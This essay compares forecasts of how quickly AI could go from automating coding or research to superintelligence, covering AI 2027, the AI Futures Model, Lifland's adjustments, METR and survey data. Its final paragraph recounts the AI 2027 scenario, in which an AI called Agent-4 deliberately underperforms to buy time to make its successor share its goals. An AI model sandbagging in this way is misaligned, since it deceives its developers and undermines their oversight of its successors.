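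### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and three others published *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario of the next few years. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks during 2027. They describe this pace as roughly their median guess but say it could be up to about five times faster or slower, so the change could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

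Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, start with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best coder. The company can run 30 copies for each of its researchers using only 5% of its computing power. For each later milestone, they guess how long people would need to reach it without AI help or larger training runs, then guess how much AI would speed up the work.

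The last column below is a rough calculation from their central values. It assumes that equal amounts of work multiply the speed-up by equal factors.

| Step | Time with people alone | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best AI researcher | 4 years | 5-fold, rising to 25-fold | 5 months |
| Best AI researcher to an AI vastly better at AI research | 19 years | 25-fold, rising to 250-fold | 4 months |
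| Vastly better AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250-fold, rising to 2,000-fold | 2 months |

On these numbers, 118 years of human research would take about ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median is 13 months, and their 80% interval runs from three months to more than 70 years. The interval is so wide because the inputs are very uncertain, and for the last step alone, they think people might need anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years.

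They explain the first step, from a superhuman coder to an AI as good as the best researcher, in the most detail. They give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be that good. Otherwise, it might need new training that costs no more than before (25%, about two years of human work), new training that needs much more computation (30%, about five years), or a scientific advance (30%, also about five years). They estimate that this step would take 0.3 years with AI help, while a group of four outside forecasters estimated 0.55 years.

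The assumed speed-ups matter even more. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results. For the later speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 times, they assume that much better researchers can overcome most of that delay without larger training runs. If the supply of chips instead limited research to five times its old pace, 118 years of work would take almost 24 years.

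### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland's group replaced this method with a simulation. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses five main milestones:

- An automated coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher's judgement and can fully automate AI research.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is further ahead of the company's best researcher than that person is of the median one, by a factor of two.
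- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence leads the best humans by twice as much as the best humans lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The project measures these leads in standard deviations (SDs). In Greenblatt's imagined profession, where the best person is 5 SDs above the median, a superintelligence would have to lead that person by 10 SDs. The system in his example leads by about 6 SDs, so it would not qualify.

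The simulation focuses on research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Faster coding helps less and less once a company runs short of chips for experiments, whereas better judgement makes each experiment more valuable. Lifland now estimates that the best researcher at a company gets about four times as much from each experiment as the median one. If each further standard deviation of ability multiplies that value by the same factor, a superintelligent AI researcher would get 16 times as much from each experiment as the best human.

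Better judgement leads to better AI, which has better judgement still. Whether this loop can speed up without more chips or better coding depends on two quantities. One, *m*, is the number of times research judgement doubles for each doubling of effective compute. The other, β, describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find. The time AI needs to double its speed-up of research then changes as follows:

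next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β/*m* − 1)

With Lifland's central values of 0.315 for β and 0.248 for *m*, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last. This corresponds to returns to software research, *r*, of about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden's figure is 1.2, but it also counts gains from extra copies. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, but only 17% show a speed-up as sharp as in the AI 2027 forecast, where each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

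The project estimates *m* partly from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various measures. This is a reasonable starting point, but extrapolating beyond the human range is as uncertain as Greenblatt's conversion.

Superintelligence can still arrive quickly even if the loop is slowing. The simulation lets the company's stock of chips grow, which the AI 2027 forecast did not, and further gains in coding help a little. Some runs go from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until the company has more computing power.

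### Lifland's adjustments

With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within one year of an automated coder, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. His own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%. His median interval is therefore less than three years, compared with more than three for the model.

He raises the chances mainly because the model leaves out AI that designs better chips, helps manufacture them and automates the wider economy. These changes take longer than software research, so he raises the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. He also expects companies with plentiful AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments. He thinks undiscovered mistakes in the model would probably make the real interval longer, but that the reasons for a shorter one are stronger.

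AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows how much these adjustments matter. Lifland's median date for an automated coder is about 1.5 years later than the model's, but his median date for top-expert-dominating AI is 1.5 years earlier, so the gap between them is about three years shorter in his forecast. His adjustments may well be right, but the short interval comes largely from his judgement about what the model omits.

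Kokotajlo's median time from automated coder to superintelligence was even shorter, about a year and a half. He considers the model the best available but trusts it less for this interval than for dates, because the process is so poorly understood. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence about the process over the following year, and thought arguments about how to build the model mattered more than its exact inputs.

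One such argument is over whether an earlier arrival of human-level AI would also mean a faster rise to superintelligence. In the model, it usually does. Among simulations in which a superhuman coder appears in 2027, 35% show AI progress speeding up more sharply than in the AI 2027 forecast, about twice the share across all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is correct. If human-level AI arrives later, companies will have accumulated many more chips, and the first methods to work may use them very inefficiently. Researchers could then make large gains quickly by using the chips better, as in the compute overhang argument.

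### Updates in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts earlier but hardly changed the interval between milestones. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. The forecasts changed mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected, which is evidence about how soon people will automate coding but much weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. Kokotajlo also made small changes that slightly sped up the later stages.

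In the AXRP interview, Lifland puts his median time from automated coder to superintelligence at two years and gives a 20% chance that it takes more than about ten years. The dates he mentions match the project's forecasts from before the April update, so the interval may also be slightly out of date.

In a later update, AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs that put new software into use. This made very fast rises less likely. Including retraining hardly changed Davidson and Houlden's results, but they had already allowed for the initial delay, whereas AI Futures Project had left it out.

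Other evidence led Lifland to expect faster progress in research judgement. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at judging research questions with checkable answers. This gives some support to the fast view, but the hardest part of research judgement may be choosing questions whose answers nobody can check for months.

Brendan Halstead, the project's third forecaster, adjusted the simulated time from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. To allow for automated chip production, he gave each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, because real research has many steps that an idealised model leaves out, such as the retraining delay, which the project itself had missed until recently.

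The project also estimates that AI has progressed at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder. At the slower pace, it would take 10 to 13 months. But people still did most of the research during the period checked, so the comparison is weak evidence about how quickly AI would improve once it did the research itself.

### AI researchers and sceptics

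AI Impacts has surveyed a much larger group, researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In its 2022 survey, the median answers were a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance that they would exist within 30 years of it.

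These answers are far more cautious than Lifland's, even though his two-year median starts from an earlier milestone. But most of the researchers had probably spent little time on the question, and the survey's wording can change its results greatly. In 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every possible task was 2047, while the median date for machines that can fully automate every occupation was 2116. The two descriptions are so similar that the 69-year gap is hard to explain as considered opinion. The answers about the interval may be just as sensitive to wording.

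Some sceptics expect the move from human-level AI to superintelligence to be slow. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts that it will take years and perhaps decades, and Erdil and Barnett think a shortage of chips would end a software-only acceleration early. Christiano thinks a gradual rise is more likely, but he counts the economic changes before AGI as part of that rise, so his view is compatible with a short final step.

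Others doubt that there will be a clear moment when AI reaches human level. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that AI gets ever closer to automating all AI research but never does, so people have to do the rest. When AI does 99% of the tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the last 1%, which makes their labour 100 times as productive. At 99.9%, the multiple would be 1,000.

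In most of METR's simulations, research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its present level by 2035, although full automation never happens. METR doesn't forecast when superintelligence would follow, and notes that superhuman research judgement could make progress faster than the model allows. But if AI can speed up research this much before it automates the last few tasks, much of the rise in ability could come before human-level AGI, and superintelligence could follow soon after AGI without any sudden acceleration.

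### The forecasts compared

| Forecast | Starts with | Ends with | Method | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 | superhuman coder | superintelligence | guessed research times and speed-ups | median about 1 year; 80% interval from 3 months to over 70 years |
| AI Futures Project, model with Lifland's inputs | automated coder | superintelligence | simulation | 26% within 1 year, 43% within 3 |
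| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | automated coder | superintelligence | simulation adjusted by judgement | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Lifland in AXRP | automated coder | superintelligence | simulation adjusted by judgement | median 2 years; 20% chance of more than about 10 |
| Lifland in AXRP | automated coder | AI that matches top experts | simulation adjusted by judgement | median 1.25 years |
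| Greenblatt | full automation of AI research | about 6 SDs above the best person | extrapolation from past progress | about 1 year |
| Davidson | AI that can do all human jobs | significantly superhuman AI | economic model | within about 1 year |
| Byrnes | first impressive results from a new, brain-like method | superintelligence | argument from how the brain learns | 0 to 30 person-years of research |
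| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | AI better and cheaper than workers at every task | AI vastly better at all professions | survey of AI researchers | 10% within 2 years, 60% within 30 |
| *Intermediate Superintelligence* | AI modestly better than people | AI far better than people | argument from limits on ordinary work | years, perhaps decades |

The forecasts in the first few rows are not independent, because many of the same people made them. Greenblatt and the AI Futures forecasters also consult one another, so the agreement on one or two years is weaker evidence than it looks.

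### How much do definitions explain?

Much of the difference among the shorter forecasts comes from their starting points. An automated coder might still choose experiments badly and lack many skills outside programming, so it isn't yet human-level AGI. Lifland expects AI to need about 1.25 of his two years just to match top experts. His median dates for top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence, about 2035 and 2036 in the interview, are a year apart. The gap between median dates isn't an exact measure of the interval, and it tends to overstate it in forecasts like his, which include long delays. He therefore probably expects AI to go from human-level AGI to superintelligence in a year or less.

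The time to superintelligence also depends on how superintelligence is defined. Suppose an AI starts level with the best person in every field and gains 7.2 SDs a year, the pace in Greenblatt's example. If superintelligence only means surpassing people in virtually all domains, the AI would reach it almost at once. If it means leading by 10 SDs, as AI Futures Project requires, the AI would need about 17 months at that pace. If it means outperforming large organisations, as Genewein and colleagues suggest, the time depends on how many copies of the AI the company can run and how well they cooperate.

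Some forecasts are about how fast AI research will progress, not how capable AI will become. Davidson and Houlden's 60% is the chance of three years of progress within one year, not the chance of superintelligence within that year. That much progress might be enough under a weak definition of superintelligence but would probably not produce a 10-SD lead. Chan and colleagues likewise define an intelligence explosion by how much it speeds up progress, so one could happen and end before AI became superintelligent.

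Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. The AI Impacts respondents started with AI that was already better than people at every task, yet most gave it only a small chance of becoming vastly better within two years. *Intermediate Superintelligence* also starts beyond human level and still predicts a long wait. To reconcile these views with Lifland's, we would need to know how far better judgement can make up for a shortage of experiments. Lifland's forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI improves at research judgement as it becomes more capable, which he says hardly anyone outside the AI companies has studied.

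### What if somebody slows it down?

Most of these forecasts describe how fast AI could improve if nobody deliberately held it back. AI Futures Project made this explicit only in its later 2026 update, which forecasts development at the fastest technically feasible pace. Its earlier documents implied that the forecasters had allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but the forecasters had given this little thought and some had left them out. METR similarly predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless people deliberately slow development. Davidson and Houlden model only technical limits, and AI Impacts asked its respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

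A deliberate delay would matter more for the interval between AGI and superintelligence than for the date of AGI, because that interval may be short. A six-month pause would lengthen a ten-year wait for AGI by 5%, but a one-year passage to superintelligence by 50%. A limit on computing power could add more than a fixed delay, because it would also reduce the number of experiments that automated researchers could run. AI Futures Project added training runs to its simulation partly to estimate the effect of such limits.

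The AI itself might cause a delay. In *AI 2027*, as Lifland recalls it, an AI called Agent-4 works below its full ability for a while so that it has more time to make its successor share its goals.
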